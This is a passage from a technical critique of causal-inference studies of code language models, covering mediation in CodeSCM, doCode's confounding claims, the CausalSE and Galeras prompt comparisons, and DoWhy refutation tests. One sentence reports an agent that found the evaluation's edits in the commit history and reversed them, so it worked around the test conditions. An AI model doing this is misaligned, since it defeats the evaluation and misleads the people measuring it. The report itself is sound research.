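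A small net change in accuracy can also hide many changes in individual results. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of checks for chip designs, reports that renaming identifiers raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's accuracy by 9.8 points but made 19.5% of its previously correct results wrong.

### Whether the edits leave the mediators unchanged

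The direct effects in CodeSCM depend on the claim that an edit leaves the mediator unchanged, or M(edited) = M(original). Gupta and colleagues justify this claim by what the text means to a person, and describe the mediators as "mimicking a human mental model". They don't measure either mediator in the code models. *Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2024), a review, notes that traditional mediation analysis requires an observed and measurable mediator.

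Suppose first that the mediators describe the text itself, such as what the code does when it runs. The claim is then plausible for most of the edits, and we can partly check it by running the code. It can be false, for example, when a function returns a dictionary or `None`. Python can test the result with `==` but raises an error for `>=`, so the rewritten example no longer describes a correct function.

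If the mediators instead describe how the code model represents the meaning, there is little reason to assume that an edit leaves them unchanged. A model might process `==` correctly but fail to combine `>=` and `<=` into an equality. The resulting loss of accuracy would be an indirect effect through the mediator. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two inequalities make it harder for the model to reason about the code's logic, which is consistent with an indirect effect.

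Dead code in Java raises the same problem. It increased GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 43.64% to 61.82% on 55 tasks, apparently because the model less often wrapped its answer in a class it had invented. The dead code may have given the model a useful hint about the expected format, and it's misleading to call the use of such a hint a spurious correlation.

The results also depend on which edit the researchers choose. In a second experiment with WizardCoder on mMBPP+, they replaced `assert x == y` with `assert not x != y`, and the loss was 3.23 points instead of 0.75. The examples had the largest direct effect of the four parts in this experiment, whereas the code structure did in the first. Both edits are supposed to measure the same path from the examples to the outcome, so the difference in results must come from the edits themselves or from chance.

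### What removing a part changes

Removing part of a prompt takes away that part's meaning, but it also creates a prompt unlike those the model normally receives. In Java, removing the code structure reduced GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy to zero. Gupta and colleagues found that without this structure in the prompt, models generated their own entry points for the code, so tests could fail even when the logic was right.

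Replacing function names may have had a similar side effect. It lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score on mMBPP+ by 42.86 points, more than twice the 19.05-point drop from removing the instructions. The percentage of its failures that were runtime errors also rose by 32 points. Such errors would occur if the model gave its function a different name from the one the tests called, though the published error counts don't show how often this happened.

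The effect of removing part of a prompt also depends on what remains. Without instructions, GPT-4 Turbo still solved about 40% of the HumanEval+ tasks. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that it had memorized the benchmark, but the function name and examples can be enough to work out a simple task. When they replaced the function name, the model restored the original in 11.5% of cases, which is better evidence of memorization. If the name and the instructions contain the same information, removing only one may do little harm, and the effect of each removal will understate how much the model uses that information.

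### Simple prefixes and confounding

Gupta and colleagues required their edits both to preserve the original prompt's meaning and to be independent of the prompt. They therefore chose simple prefixes and suffixes over methods such as back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, because the wording it produces depends on the original text.

A fixed prefix gives every task the same version of the treatment. The edit doesn't need to be independent of the task to prevent confounding here, because each task appears with and without it. Back-translation would give a valid average effect of back-translating these prompts, although it might also change their meaning. However, fixed prefixes cover very little of the variation in how people write, so a model could be unaffected by `DOCSTRING:` and still be sensitive to ordinary differences in phrasing.

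The paper assumes there are no confounders and leaves investigating them to future work, suggesting the back-door criterion as a possible extension. This assumption is mostly harmless for the effects of the edits and removals on accuracy. But mediation also requires that nothing confounds the mediator and the outcome, and controlling the prompt doesn't guarantee this. For example, a difficult task may be harder for the model both to represent correctly and to program. Adjusting for difficulty would not be enough to estimate the path through the mediator, because there are no measurements of the mediator.

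### Looking for a mediator inside the model

With open weights, researchers can measure a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute from the input. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found that renaming variables only slightly changed the activations in the middle layers of two code models. These layers are plausible places to look for a mediator that represents the code's meaning. But even a small difference in activations could change the output.

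In activation patching, researchers intervene on the mediator by copying activations from one run into another, then measure how the output changes. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) treats this as a form of causal mediation analysis, and *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) applies it to code models. To test an edited prompt, a researcher could save some activations from the original prompt and insert them while the model processes the edited one. This gives Y(1, M(0)), with the chosen activations as M.

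Copying all of one layer's activations would leave no direct effect on the next token, because the later layers receive their input only from that layer. Copying fewer activations leaves other paths open, but the researcher then needs separate evidence that the copied activations represent the meaning of the code. For their renaming experiments, Shen and colleagues present the path from names through the model's internal representation to its output as a schematic illustration, not an identified mechanism.

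### The effect of each edit without the mediators

If we drop the mediators from CodeSCM, each result still estimates the effect of the edit as performed, E[Y(edited) − Y(original)]. Removing the instructions from HumanEval+ prompts lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 42.08 points, and rewriting the examples as inequalities lowered it by 2.44. Neither estimate assumes anything about what the model understood. The 2.44-point drop is no longer a "direct effect" in the sense of mediation analysis, and it doesn't show that the model relied on a spurious correlation.

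A researcher can use only edits that preserve meaning, as long as the definition of meaning applies to the code. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) treat two versions of a repository as equivalent if, for every possible input, they return the same values, raise the same exceptions and have the same external effects. The researchers checked their 14 kinds of edit with about 43,000 tests, which is strong evidence of equivalence but not proof. Their estimand is the agent's success rate on the original repository minus its average success rate over randomly edited versions.

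Agents based on four models from 2025 and 2026 attempted 54 software tasks, with 20 runs on the original repository and one on each of 20 edited versions. The success rate fell by up to 6.7 percentage points on the edited versions, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a keyword from the task description and was sidetracked by unused strings containing it. These strings changed the search results without changing the program's behaviour. CodeSCM would require a decision about whether they changed the meaning of the code, while this estimand includes their effect either way.

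The estimand is the effect of giving an agent an edited repository, which can differ from the effect of working on edited code. For example, one agent found the edits in the commit history and reversed them before making its final changes.

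## What published studies of code models identified

Researchers who study code models often report a correlation next to an estimated causal effect. When the two differ, they usually conclude that a confounder produced the correlation. This conclusion follows only if both numbers measure the same difference on the same scale, and if the treated and untreated code differ in the confounder. Several published studies don't meet these conditions.

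### The seven doCode experiments

Palacio and colleagues demonstrated doCode with seven experiments. The models were small even for the time: a simple recurrent network (RNN), gated recurrent networks (GRUs), versions of GPT-2, and CodeBERT, a public model that fills in hidden tokens. For back-door adjustment, they used propensity score matching, or linear regression when the treatment was numerical.

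| Treatment | Data | Outcome | Criterion | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instead of buggy code | 64,722 Java methods | Loss; token probabilities | Back-door | Loss: −0.0003 (RNN), −0.00002 (GRU), −0.0002 (GPT-2) |
| Removing comments | 6,664 Java methods | Loss; token probabilities | Back-door | Loss: 0.0023 (RNN), 0.00003 (GRU), 0.0026 (GPT-2) |
| Edit distance between Type II clones | 666 Java methods | Difference in loss | Back-door; instrument | 0.56 to 0.87; 0.0008 to 0.0018 |
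| Edit distance between Type III clones | 8,097 Java methods | Difference in loss | Back-door; instrument | −0.27 to 0.11; −0.25 to 0.72 |
| Number of layers | CodeSearchNet Java methods | Loss; token probabilities | Back-door | Loss: −0.006 (GRU), −0.012 (GPT-2) |
| Number of units per layer | CodeSearchNet Java methods | Loss; token probabilities | Back-door | Probability of "block" tokens: −0.000005 (GRU) |
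| Hiding one syntactic type or random tokens | 8,299 Python methods | Similarity of syntax trees | Back-door | −0.03 to −0.17, depending on the type |

### Bugs and the loss on Java methods

In the bug experiment, Palacio and colleagues measured association with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The distance between the losses on buggy and fixed methods was 0.73 for the RNN, 0.23 for the GRU and 0.67 for GPT-2, but the estimated effects were close to zero. They took this contrast to confirm confounding, perhaps by the number of tokens.

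Buggy and fixed methods have almost the same token counts, with a distance of only 0.06 between the two distributions. If the bug had no effect and length were the only confounder, loss would depend on length in the same way in both groups. Applying the same process to two distributions cannot increase the distance between them, so the distance between the losses could be at most 0.06. The other code measures also had similar distributions in the two groups. A combination of measures could separate the groups better than any single measure, but the paper gives no evidence that one does.

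The distances may instead be large because of bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and records a statistic, such as the mean, for each sample. Bootstrapped means vary much less than individual losses, and vary less as the dataset grows, so a tiny difference between two groups can produce two distributions that barely overlap.

Suppose the mean losses of two groups differ by 1% of the standard deviation of individual losses. If the distributions are normal and we ignore chance differences between the samples, the distances are roughly as follows.

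| Methods in each group | Distance between individual losses | Distance between bootstrapped means |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.40 |
| 32,000 | 0.004 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.89 |

If half of the 64,722 methods are buggy, each group has about 32,000, and a difference this small would give a distance close to the reported 0.67.

Palacio and colleagues say they bootstrapped the losses in a figure about clones, which shows distances of 0.3 to 1. They don't say whether they did the same for bugs, but their plot of GPT-2's losses suggests they did. They describe the buggy and fixed methods in that plot as equally distributed. If the distance of 0.67 came from individual losses rather than bootstrapped ones, the plot would show a clear gap, because two normal distributions at that distance would have means almost two standard deviations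 apart.

Even a distance between individual losses would not be comparable with an ATE, because it has no sign or unit and also reflects differences in spread. Comparing the difference in mean loss before and after adjustment would measure the confounding that adjustment removes, but Palacio and colleagues report only the adjusted difference.

The text and the table also disagree on the results for separate token categories. For the GRU's predictions of block tokens in the bug data, the distance is 0.626 in the text and 0.374 in the table. For GPT-2's predictions of operators in the comment data, it is 0.998 in the text and 0.002 in the table. The two numbers add up to 1 in all five cases discussed in the text, so one of them is probably a similarity. A "strong correlation" in the text could therefore mean that the distributions were almost identical.

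The near-zero effect of fixing a bug is plausible without any confounding. Many fixes change only a few tokens, so the average loss over a whole method may hardly change. A small change in loss is compatible with the large fall in pass rates that Dinh and colleagues found, because a single wrong operator can make a program fail.

For comments, the distances were smaller (0.18 to 0.25) and the estimated effects were also near zero. When Palacio and colleagues re-analysed the data, these estimates changed. They suggested hidden confounders, too little data or a wrong graph as possible reasons. Another possible reason is that they adjusted for a mediator. The number of unique words was the measure most strongly correlated with the loss of the RNN and GPT-2. If the researchers counted words in comments, removing the comments would change this number, and adjusting for it would remove part of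 the effect.

### Effects per layer and per unit

The number of layers in GPT-2 had a correlation of 0.725 with the average probability of block tokens, but the estimated effect was only 0.018. Palacio and colleagues again concluded that there was confounding. However, a correlation has no unit, while a regression slope is the change in the outcome per unit of treatment. With a single explanatory variable,

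slope = r × s_Y / s_T

where r is the correlation and s_Y and s_T are the standard deviations of the outcome and the treatment. The networks had 6, 12 and 24 layers. If each contributed the same number of scores, s_T is 7.5, and a correlation of 0.725 gives a slope of 0.018 when s_Y is about 0.19. The two results would then describe the same relationship.

If the researchers coded the treatment as the number of layers, going from 6 to 24 layers would raise the average probability by 18 × 0.018 = 0.32, which is a large effect. If they rescaled it first, 0.018 would be the change for a step other than one layer. The estimate describes only these three networks, no matter how many methods they score.

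The effect of the number of units may also look tiny partly because it is reported per unit. The GRUs had 512, 1,024 or 2,048 units per layer, so a slope of −0.000005 per unit amounts to a change of about −0.008 between the smallest and largest networks, which is still small but about 1,500 times the published number.

### An effect that appears after adjustment

For identifiers in the CodeBERT experiment, the correlation between treatment and similarity was 0.0024, but the estimated effect was −0.075.

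For two groups of equal size, the difference in means is 2 × r × s_Y. An outcome between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the difference in mean similarity can't exceed 0.0024. Since every method appears in both groups, adjusting for its attributes should leave this difference almost unchanged. The −0.075 probably comes from the estimation procedure or a different subset of the data.

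The direction of the effects is uncertain too. Palacio and colleagues conclude that hiding random tokens affects predictions more than hiding a syntactic type, but elsewhere in the paper they write that the model predicts syntactic types no better than random tokens. The negative estimates support the first statement only if random hiding is coded as T = 1. That would match the bug experiment, where they unusually coded the control group as T = 1.

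### Token count as an instrument for clone edits

Clones are pieces of code that do the same thing. Type II clones differ only in details such as names, literal values and layout, while Type III clones can also differ in their statements. The treatment was the Levenshtein distance between two cloned methods, the number of small edits needed to turn one into the other. The outcome was the difference between the model's losses on the two methods.

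Palacio and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the two methods is arbitrary. Swapping them leaves the edit distance unchanged but reverses the sign of the difference in loss. Unless the researchers used absolute differences, the estimated effect depends partly on this arbitrary order.

They estimated the effect in two ways, and the results for Type II clones differ by a factor of more than 300.

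| Model | Type II, back-door | Type II, instrument | Type III, back-door | Type III, instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.63 | 0.0008 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| GRU | 0.87 | 0.0018 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| GPT-2 | 0.56 | 0.0017 | −0.27 | −0.25 |

The instrument was the number of tokens, which probably also affects the loss directly, because longer methods have more room for a large difference in loss even when the number of edits is the same. Its correlation with the loss in the bug data, which is as high as 0.88, also suggests a direct effect.

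We can calculate the resulting bias in a linear model. Suppose each edit changes the outcome by b, each extra token adds π edits, and each extra token also changes the outcome directly by c. The instrumental-variable estimate is then

b + c / π

If edits have no effect (b = 0) but each token adds 0.5 edits and length has a direct effect of 0.001 per token, the estimate is 0.002. This is about as large as the published estimates for Type II clones, so those estimates could come entirely from the direct effect of length.

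The back-door estimates of 0.56 to 0.87 are doubtful for a related reason. Longer methods also have more room for edits, so length is probably a confounder. Palacio and colleagues treated it as an instrument and so did not adjust for it. The estimates may therefore be heavily confounded. Different scaling of the variables in the two analyses might also explain some of the gap.

There is also little evidence that token count predicts the edit distance. Palacio and colleagues mention a "subtle correlation", but the table they cite compares the token counts of the first and second methods in the pairs. Two sets of methods can have the same distribution of lengths whether or not longer methods have more edits.

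They write in their discussion that the versions of these graphs with token count as an instrument were not robust, and that researchers need better tools for finding instruments. They still list the effect of Type II clones among their main findings. In their summary, they describe clones in the training data, but the experiment used clones only to test models they had trained on a separate dataset.

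### Estimands in four later studies

Later studies mostly used larger models and treatments the researchers could set. In *Benchmarking Causal Study to Interpret Large Language Models for Source Code* (2023), Rodriguez-Cardenas, Palacio and colleagues introduced Galeras, a collection of Python methods for testing code models, and used it to compare prompts for ChatGPT. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues made a similar comparison with GPT-3 in their work on CausalSE.

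In *Benchmarking and Explaining Large Language Model-based Code Generation* (2023), Ji, Ma and colleagues studied how properties of a prompt affect the generated code. They presented a later version in 2025 at ISSTA, a conference on software testing. *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code* (Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) studied "code smells", patterns that make code harder to read or maintain.

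| Study | Estimand | How the treatment got its value |
|---|---|---|
| Galeras | Mean change in the similarity of ChatGPT's completion to the original code when another prompt replaces the control prompt | The researchers applied the prompts to the same set of methods |
| CausalSE | Mean change in the distance of GPT-3's completion from the original code when another template replaces the control template | The researchers applied every template to every snippet |
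| Ji and colleagues | Effect of a property of the prompt on a property of the generated code | The researchers rephrased prompts, and each property took whatever value resulted |
| Velasco and colleagues: model size, architecture and prompt | Mean change in the probability a model gives to existing smelly code | The researchers scored the same snippets under each condition |
| Velasco and colleagues: decoding method | Difference in the probability a model gives to smells it has written itself | The researchers chose the method, but the method affected which smells they could score |

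### Adjustment in CausalSE

The control template in CausalSE contains the beginning of a method and an instruction to complete it. According to the published description, the first alternative contains only the method's signature (its name and parameters) and an instruction to write code without comments. The second contains the signature, the beginning of the method and an English description of its purpose. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues averaged the results of five completions for each prompt. The outcome is the normalized edit distance from the original code, so lower is better.

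Since every snippet went through all three templates, back-door adjustment should return the raw difference in means, and it does except when the researchers used matching.

| Method | First alternative minus control | Second alternative minus control |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference in means | 0.0090 | −0.0083 |
| Stratifying or weighting by propensity score | 0.0090 | −0.0083 |
| Matching on propensity score | 0.0042 | −0.0098 |
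| Prompt length as instrument | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues conclude that confounders, rather than the prompts, caused the observed differences, and that the prompts had no statistically significant effect in the causal analysis. Only the matching results support the claim of no significant effect, since stratification and weighting gave p-values of 0.001. The raw means have standard errors of about 0.0009, so both differences are about seven standard errors from zero, even without the extra precision from pairing.

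Matching probably gave noisier results because the propensity scores contain almost no information here. A snippet of any length and complexity is equally likely to appear under either template, so every score should be close to one half, and matching on these scores can pair unrelated snippets. Pairing each snippet with itself would have returned the raw difference exactly.

The effects are not negligible relative to the control group's mean distance of 0.048. The first alternative template raises the distance by 19%, and the second lowers it by 17%. Cosine similarity, another measure of closeness to the original code, shows the same pattern, with 0.434 for the first alternative, 0.526 for the control and 0.577 for the second. CodeBLEU, which also compares code structure, gives the same order with smaller differences. The experiment is therefore evidence that changing the template has an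 effect, but it can't determine which part of the template was responsible.

### Prompt length as part of the treatment

The instrumental-variable estimates of 0.14 are about three times the control group's mean, and they have the wrong sign for the second alternative. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues call them inconclusive and suggest that hidden variables are missing from the graph. The more basic problem is that prompt length can't be an instrument for the template, because an instrument has to affect the treatment. Here the researchers chose the template, and the template determined the length.

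Prompt length also depends on the snippet, because the templates include part of its code. The graph therefore contains

```
template → prompt length ← snippet length → distance
```

If long methods are harder to reproduce, prompt length is associated with the outcome for reasons unrelated to the template.

The published summary statistics show how this can produce an estimate of 0.14. When the two groups are the same size, the covariance between prompt length and template is Δ/4, where Δ is the difference in mean prompt length. The instrumental-variable estimate is then

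difference in mean distance + C / (Δ/4)

where C is the average covariance between prompt length and distance among prompts with the same template.

The first alternative has a mean of 52.9 words and the control has 38.9, so Δ/4 is 3.5. The standard deviation is about 43 for the word counts and 0.047 for the distances. If the correlation between them is 0.23, C is about 0.46 and the estimate becomes 0.009 + 0.46/3.5 = 0.14. Even a modest tendency for longer methods to be harder would therefore outweigh the template's effect.

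For the second alternative, an estimate of 0.14 would require a correlation of 0.87, which is implausibly high. A re-analysis with an added random variable gave 0.036, which would require a correlation of only 0.26, so the second 0.14 may be a misprint. These calculations use only word count, but the study also mentions vocabulary size as an instrument.

The treatment is also in question, because the word counts suggest that the control and first-alternative prompts contained the same code. The mean, minimum and maximum are each exactly 14 words higher for the first alternative, and the standard deviation is the same. If the first alternative had supplied only the signature, its prompts would have been much shorter for long methods. The estimate of 0.0090 may therefore be the effect of different instructions rather than of removing code from the prompt.

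### The earlier comparison with ChatGPT

The Galeras experiment used 2,926 methods and similar prompts. One alternative added a request to return only code. The other used two prompts, one after the other, and included an English description of the method.

| | Control | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity to the original code | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Raw difference from control | – | −0.05 | 0.03 |
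| Adjusted effect, by stratification or weighting | – | −0.051 | 0.033 |

Adjustment again made no visible difference. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues chose their confounders for their correlations with the outcome (about 0.4 to 0.8), but none of these variables could have affected which prompt a method received in this design.

One supposed confounder was prompt size, which the prompting method itself changes. The researchers write in the main text that they controlled for prompt size, but in a note under one of their tables they write that they omitted it because of its "treatment dependency". If they did adjust for it, their estimate would no longer be the total effect of changing the prompt.

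Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues attribute the advantage of the second alternative purely to the information in the prompt. This is a claim about one path from the prompt to the outcome, but the published comparison changes the length, wording and number of prompts along with the information. To test the claim, a researcher could replace the description with irrelevant text of the same length, or put the same description into a single prompt.

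The estimated effect also depends on the choice of outcome. BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences, fell from 0.444 to 0.42 under the second alternative prompt, while CodeBLEU rose from 0.441 to 0.469. A researcher who had chosen BLEU would have concluded that this prompt made the completions worse.

### Rephrased prompts

Ji and colleagues describe prompts and generated code by properties that people can understand, and connect these properties in a causal graph. The 2025 version of this work covers three language models and more than 12 ways of adjusting a prompt. One aim is to give practical advice on changing a prompt to get better code.

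Rephrasing the same task in several ways prevents task difficulty from confounding a comparison between rephrasing methods. The effect of a particular property, such as length, is harder to identify because a prompt rewritten to be shorter may also lose an example or use different vocabulary. The researcher chose the request, but not the exact length or the other changes.

As with other edits, comparing the versions gives the effect of the whole rewrite. To isolate the effect of length, the researcher needs to measure the other changes and adjust for them, which makes the result depend on the causal graph.

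### Code smells in fixed text

Velasco and colleagues used the Propensity Smelly Score to measure how readily a model produces a smell. The score summarizes the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of that smell, and for the causal analysis they took the median. They located the smells with Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The dataset contains 500 examples of each of 41 types of smell, such as unused variables and trailing spaces.

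Three of the four treatments involve scoring the same snippets under different conditions. Velasco and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, four models of about 7 billion parameters with different architectures, and four prompts for CodeLlama. The code doesn't change between conditions, so its attributes can't confound these effects. This includes the design attributes that the researchers couldn't extract from the snippets and mention as possible confounders.

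The second comparison is labelled "architecture", but CodeLlama, Mistral, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2 also differ in their training data and tokenizers. The experiment can identify the effect of switching from one released model to another, but not the effect of architecture alone. Different tokenizers may also split the same smell into different tokens, which changes the set of probabilities used to compute the median.

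Velasco and colleagues adjusted for features such as the number of lines, tokens and syntax-tree nodes. They justified this with earlier findings, for example that sampling at a high temperature produces longer code and that larger models write more concisely. In those findings, the treatment affects the code, so the features would be mediators if the model wrote the code. If the snippets are fixed, adjusting for the features should have almost no effect.

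Some published results are puzzling. For invalid names, switching from CodeLlama to Mistral has a correlation of −0.10 with the score but an ATE of +0.24. With equal groups, an ordinary correlation has the same sign as the difference in means, and confounding by the snippets can't explain the reversal. The cause might be a transformation of the scores, the use of rank correlations or the estimation method.

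### Smells that depend on the decoding method

For the fourth treatment, the researchers cut each snippet in half and had CodeLlama complete it with one of six decoding methods, which are rules for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. They scored only the smells in the newly written half, so the decoding method affects both which smells are scored and what scores they get.

Suppose one method produces an unused variable in 10 of 100 completions, with a median score of 0.9, and another does so in 40 of 100, with a median score of 0.6. The second method has a lower median score but writes four times as many unused variables. The average treatment effect on a completion's score is undefined, because a completion without an unused variable has no score. Comparing scores only among completions that have one conditions on a consequence of the treatment, and adjusting for the length of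 the finished code doesn't fix this.

The researchers could avoid the problem by using an outcome defined for every completion, such as whether it contains the smell. They could apply each decoding method to the same beginnings and compare the percentages of completions with an unused variable. This would also answer a more practical question, since developers see the generated code rather than token probabilities.

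### Prompts that discourage smells

Velasco and colleagues report that prompts with explicit advice reduced the scores of several smells. The largest published effects, between −0.50 and −0.52, are for a missing newline at the end of a file. For the smell of putting several statements on one line, the paper's text describes a reduction, but its table gives positive effects of 0.10 to 0.15.

In a follow-up with 500 new examples of each of three smells, the researchers compared a prompt containing only the function with one that also told CodeLlama which smells to avoid.

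| Smell | Median score without the instruction | Median score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Overly general exception | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Missing final newline | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Unused import | 0.52 | 0.23 |

The score for the missing newline fell by 0.04, far less than the earlier ATE. The prompts were not identical, and this is a difference in medians rather than means, but a gap this large is another reason to doubt the scale of the published ATEs. For unused imports, the score fell by more than half. Velasco and colleagues say they scored the smelly part of each generated output in this follow-up. If they excluded outputs without the smell, the comparison has the same selection problem as the decoding experiment and could miss cases in which the instruction prevented the smell.

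## Testing and reporting the identification assumptions

Observational data can't confirm that a researcher has measured every confounder, but some checks can reveal errors in an analysis. Palacio and colleagues used four refutation tests from DoWhy, which change the data or variables and estimate the effect again. PyWhy's *Refuting Effect Estimates* describes most tests of this kind as necessary conditions, so an estimator that fails one has a problem, but passing doesn't guarantee that its answer is right.

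### The four refutation tests

| Test | What changes | Expected result | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random common cause | The analysis also adjusts for a randomly generated variable | The same estimate | An unstable estimator |
| Simulated unobserved common cause | The data now include the influence of an artificial confounder | Depends on the confounder's strength | An estimate that confounding of that strength could explain |
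| Placebo treatment | Random values replace the treatment | Zero | A programming error, or an estimator that finds effects where there are none |
| Data subset | The analysis uses random parts of the data, by default 80% | The same estimate, apart from noise | An estimate that depends on a few data points |

Unlike the other three checks, the simulated confounder has no correct result. A strong enough confounder should change the estimate drastically, but Palacio and colleagues expect the estimate not to change "drastically". PyWhy classifies such checks as sensitivity analysis.

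According to PyWhy's *dowhy.causal_refuters package*, the researcher can choose how strongly the artificial confounder affects the treatment and the outcome. For a binary treatment, the strength can be the probability that the confounder flips the treatment's value. If the researcher doesn't choose, DoWhy uses a range based on the weakest and strongest measured confounders. With this default, the test is easy to pass when the measured confounders are weak, even if an unmeasured one is strong.

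### Why three of the tests miss confounding

Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues use the random common cause to assess sensitivity to unobserved confounding. It can't do this, because a random variable has no connection with the treatment or the outcome. Let W be the random variable and Z the measured variables. Adjusting for both gives

```
Σ_z Σ_w p(y | t, z, w) p(z, w) = Σ_z Σ_w p(y | t, z) p(z) p(w)
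                               = Σ_z p(y | t, z) p(z)
```

This is the same expression as before. The derivation assumes only that W is independent of everything else, so it holds whether or not Z contains all the confounders.

In the earlier example of short and long methods, the unadjusted effect of a bug on accuracy was −0.165 and the true effect was −0.04. If nobody had recorded length, the estimate would be −0.165, which is wrong but would still pass all three tests. Apart from sampling noise, adding a random common cause leaves the estimate unchanged, and so does re-estimating it on random subsets, which have the same mix of methods as the full data. The placebo test gives zero because nothing confounds a treatment assigned at random.

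In the CausalSE study, the instrumental-variable estimate was 0.14, about 15 times the raw difference of 0.0090, which needed no adjustment. Adding a random common cause left the estimate at 0.14, and replacing the treatment with a placebo reduced it to −0.0003, so it passed both tests.

The random common cause test was more useful for the matching estimate, which moved from 0.0042 to 0.0090, the same value as the raw difference. The stratification and weighting estimates barely moved, so Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues reasonably concluded that these methods were more robust than matching.

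### doCode's test results

The table shows some of Palacio and colleagues' published results for the effect on the loss. The clone estimates come from back-door adjustment.

| Experiment and model | Original | Random cause | Simulated hidden cause | Placebo | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, GRU | −0.000023 | −0.000025 | 0.000015 | 0.000014 | −0.000037 |
| Bugs, GPT-2 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 | −0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.0002 |
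| Comments, RNN | 0.0023 | 0.0011 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |
| Comments, GPT-2 | 0.0026 | 0.0015 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 |
| Type II clones, RNN | 0.6288 | 0.6297 | 0.2950 | – | – |
| Type II clones, GRU | 0.8713 | 0.8720 | 0.4257 | – | – |
| Type III clones, GPT-2 | −0.2739 | −0.2741 | −0.2168 | – | – |
| Layers, GPT-2 | −0.0124 | −0.0124 | −0.0108 | −0.00003 | −0.0124 |

They called the results for bugs, clones and layers robust or stable, and rejected those for comments. They had too little data to run the placebo and subset tests on clones.

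Hidden confounders wouldn't make an estimate change when the analysis adds a random variable or drops a random fifth of the data, though Palacio and colleagues suggest them as the explanation for the comment results. The two re-analyses also give similar estimates, 0.0011 and 0.0012 for the RNN and 0.0015 and 0.0016 for GPT-2. These are averages over repeated runs, so the original estimates may be unlucky results from a noisy matching procedure. If so, a more stable estimator would be a better remedy than a new causal graph.

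For Type II clones, the analysis with token count as an instrument was also stable. The RNN's estimate of 0.00076 stayed the same with a random cause and moved to 0.00077 with a simulated one. Palacio and colleagues' tests rejected neither this estimate nor the one of 0.6288, although the two can't both be right unless the analyses scaled their variables differently.

By doCode's definition, the subset test should reproduce the original estimate, but in the experiment with hidden tokens the published values are mostly close to zero. For Boolean operators, the original estimate is −0.1508 and the subset result is 0.0052. Either the estimates failed the test or the column contains placebo results under the wrong label.

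### A threshold that treats both estimates alike

The simulated cause lowered the RNN's estimate for Type II clones by 53%, and the random cause lowered its estimate for comments by 52%. Any limit on the percentage change that accepted the simulated cause's result would also accept the random cause's. A limit of 25% would reject both but accept the results for Type III clones (changes of 21% to 24%) and layers (13% or 14%).

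A percentage limit doesn't work well for effects near zero. The simulated cause reversed the sign of the GRU's estimate for bugs, but both estimates are so small that the conclusion that there is almost no effect still holds.

A single limit also doesn't account for the difference between the tests. Adding a random common cause shouldn't change the estimate, so the limit for that test should depend on sampling noise. PyWhy counts a p-value below 0.05 as a failure. The doCode tables don't include standard errors, so readers can't apply this rule to the comment estimates.

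Before simulating a hidden confounder, the researcher should decide how strong a plausible one could be and how small an effect would still support the conclusion. If an effect of 0.2950 is large enough, the Type II result still holds with this particular confounder. But calling the result stable was premature, because the tables don't report the confounder's strength, so we can't tell whether it was as strong as method length, which this analysis didn't adjust for.

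### Testing what the graph implies

Researchers can test the independences that a graph implies by d-separation, as in the earlier deadline example. The usual doCode graph implies none, but adding a variable that should affect only the treatment makes it testable.

Such tests are harder when they require adjusting for a whole text, because researchers usually have to summarize it as an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) studies the errors this can cause. If the embedding leaves out relevant information, two variables that are independent given the full text can still be correlated after adjusting for the embedding. A test may therefore fail because the embedding is poor, even when the graph is correct.

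DoWhy can also check positivity. It looks for rules describing the units whose estimated probability of treatment is between 0.1 and 0.9 (the default range). If long methods are almost always buggy, for example, the researcher can exclude them and narrow the estimand.

### Negative controls

PyWhy uses "negative control" for tests such as the placebo test. Epidemiologists often use the term for an outcome that the treatment can't affect but that shares the treatment's confounders. An association between the treatment and this outcome is a sign of confounding.

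For left-to-right code models, the loss on the tokens before the bug is an unusually good negative control. The model predicts those tokens before it sees the bug, so the bug can't affect their loss through the model. The researcher can pick a random position in each bug-free method, drawn from the same distribution as the bug positions, and compare the loss on the tokens before it with the loss on the tokens before the bugs.

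In the earlier example with vague names, a bug raised the loss by 0.05, but the estimate after adjusting for length was 0.25. If the names affect predictions equally before and after the bug, the same adjustment gives a difference of 0.20 on the tokens before it. That difference would be zero if length were the only confounder, so buggy methods must differ in some other way. Subtracting it from the estimate gives the correct effect of 0.05, but only because the confounding is equally strong before and after the bug. The earlier tokens can also be a misleading control if the programmer rewrote some of those lines because of the bug.

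Another check replaces the real outcome with a simulated one, so that the treatment's true effect is known. DoWhy can fit a model that predicts the real outcome from the measured confounders, use it to generate the simulated outcome, and add any effect the researcher chooses. If the estimator doesn't recover that effect, it isn't adjusting properly for the measured confounders, though the check can't detect unmeasured ones.

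### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

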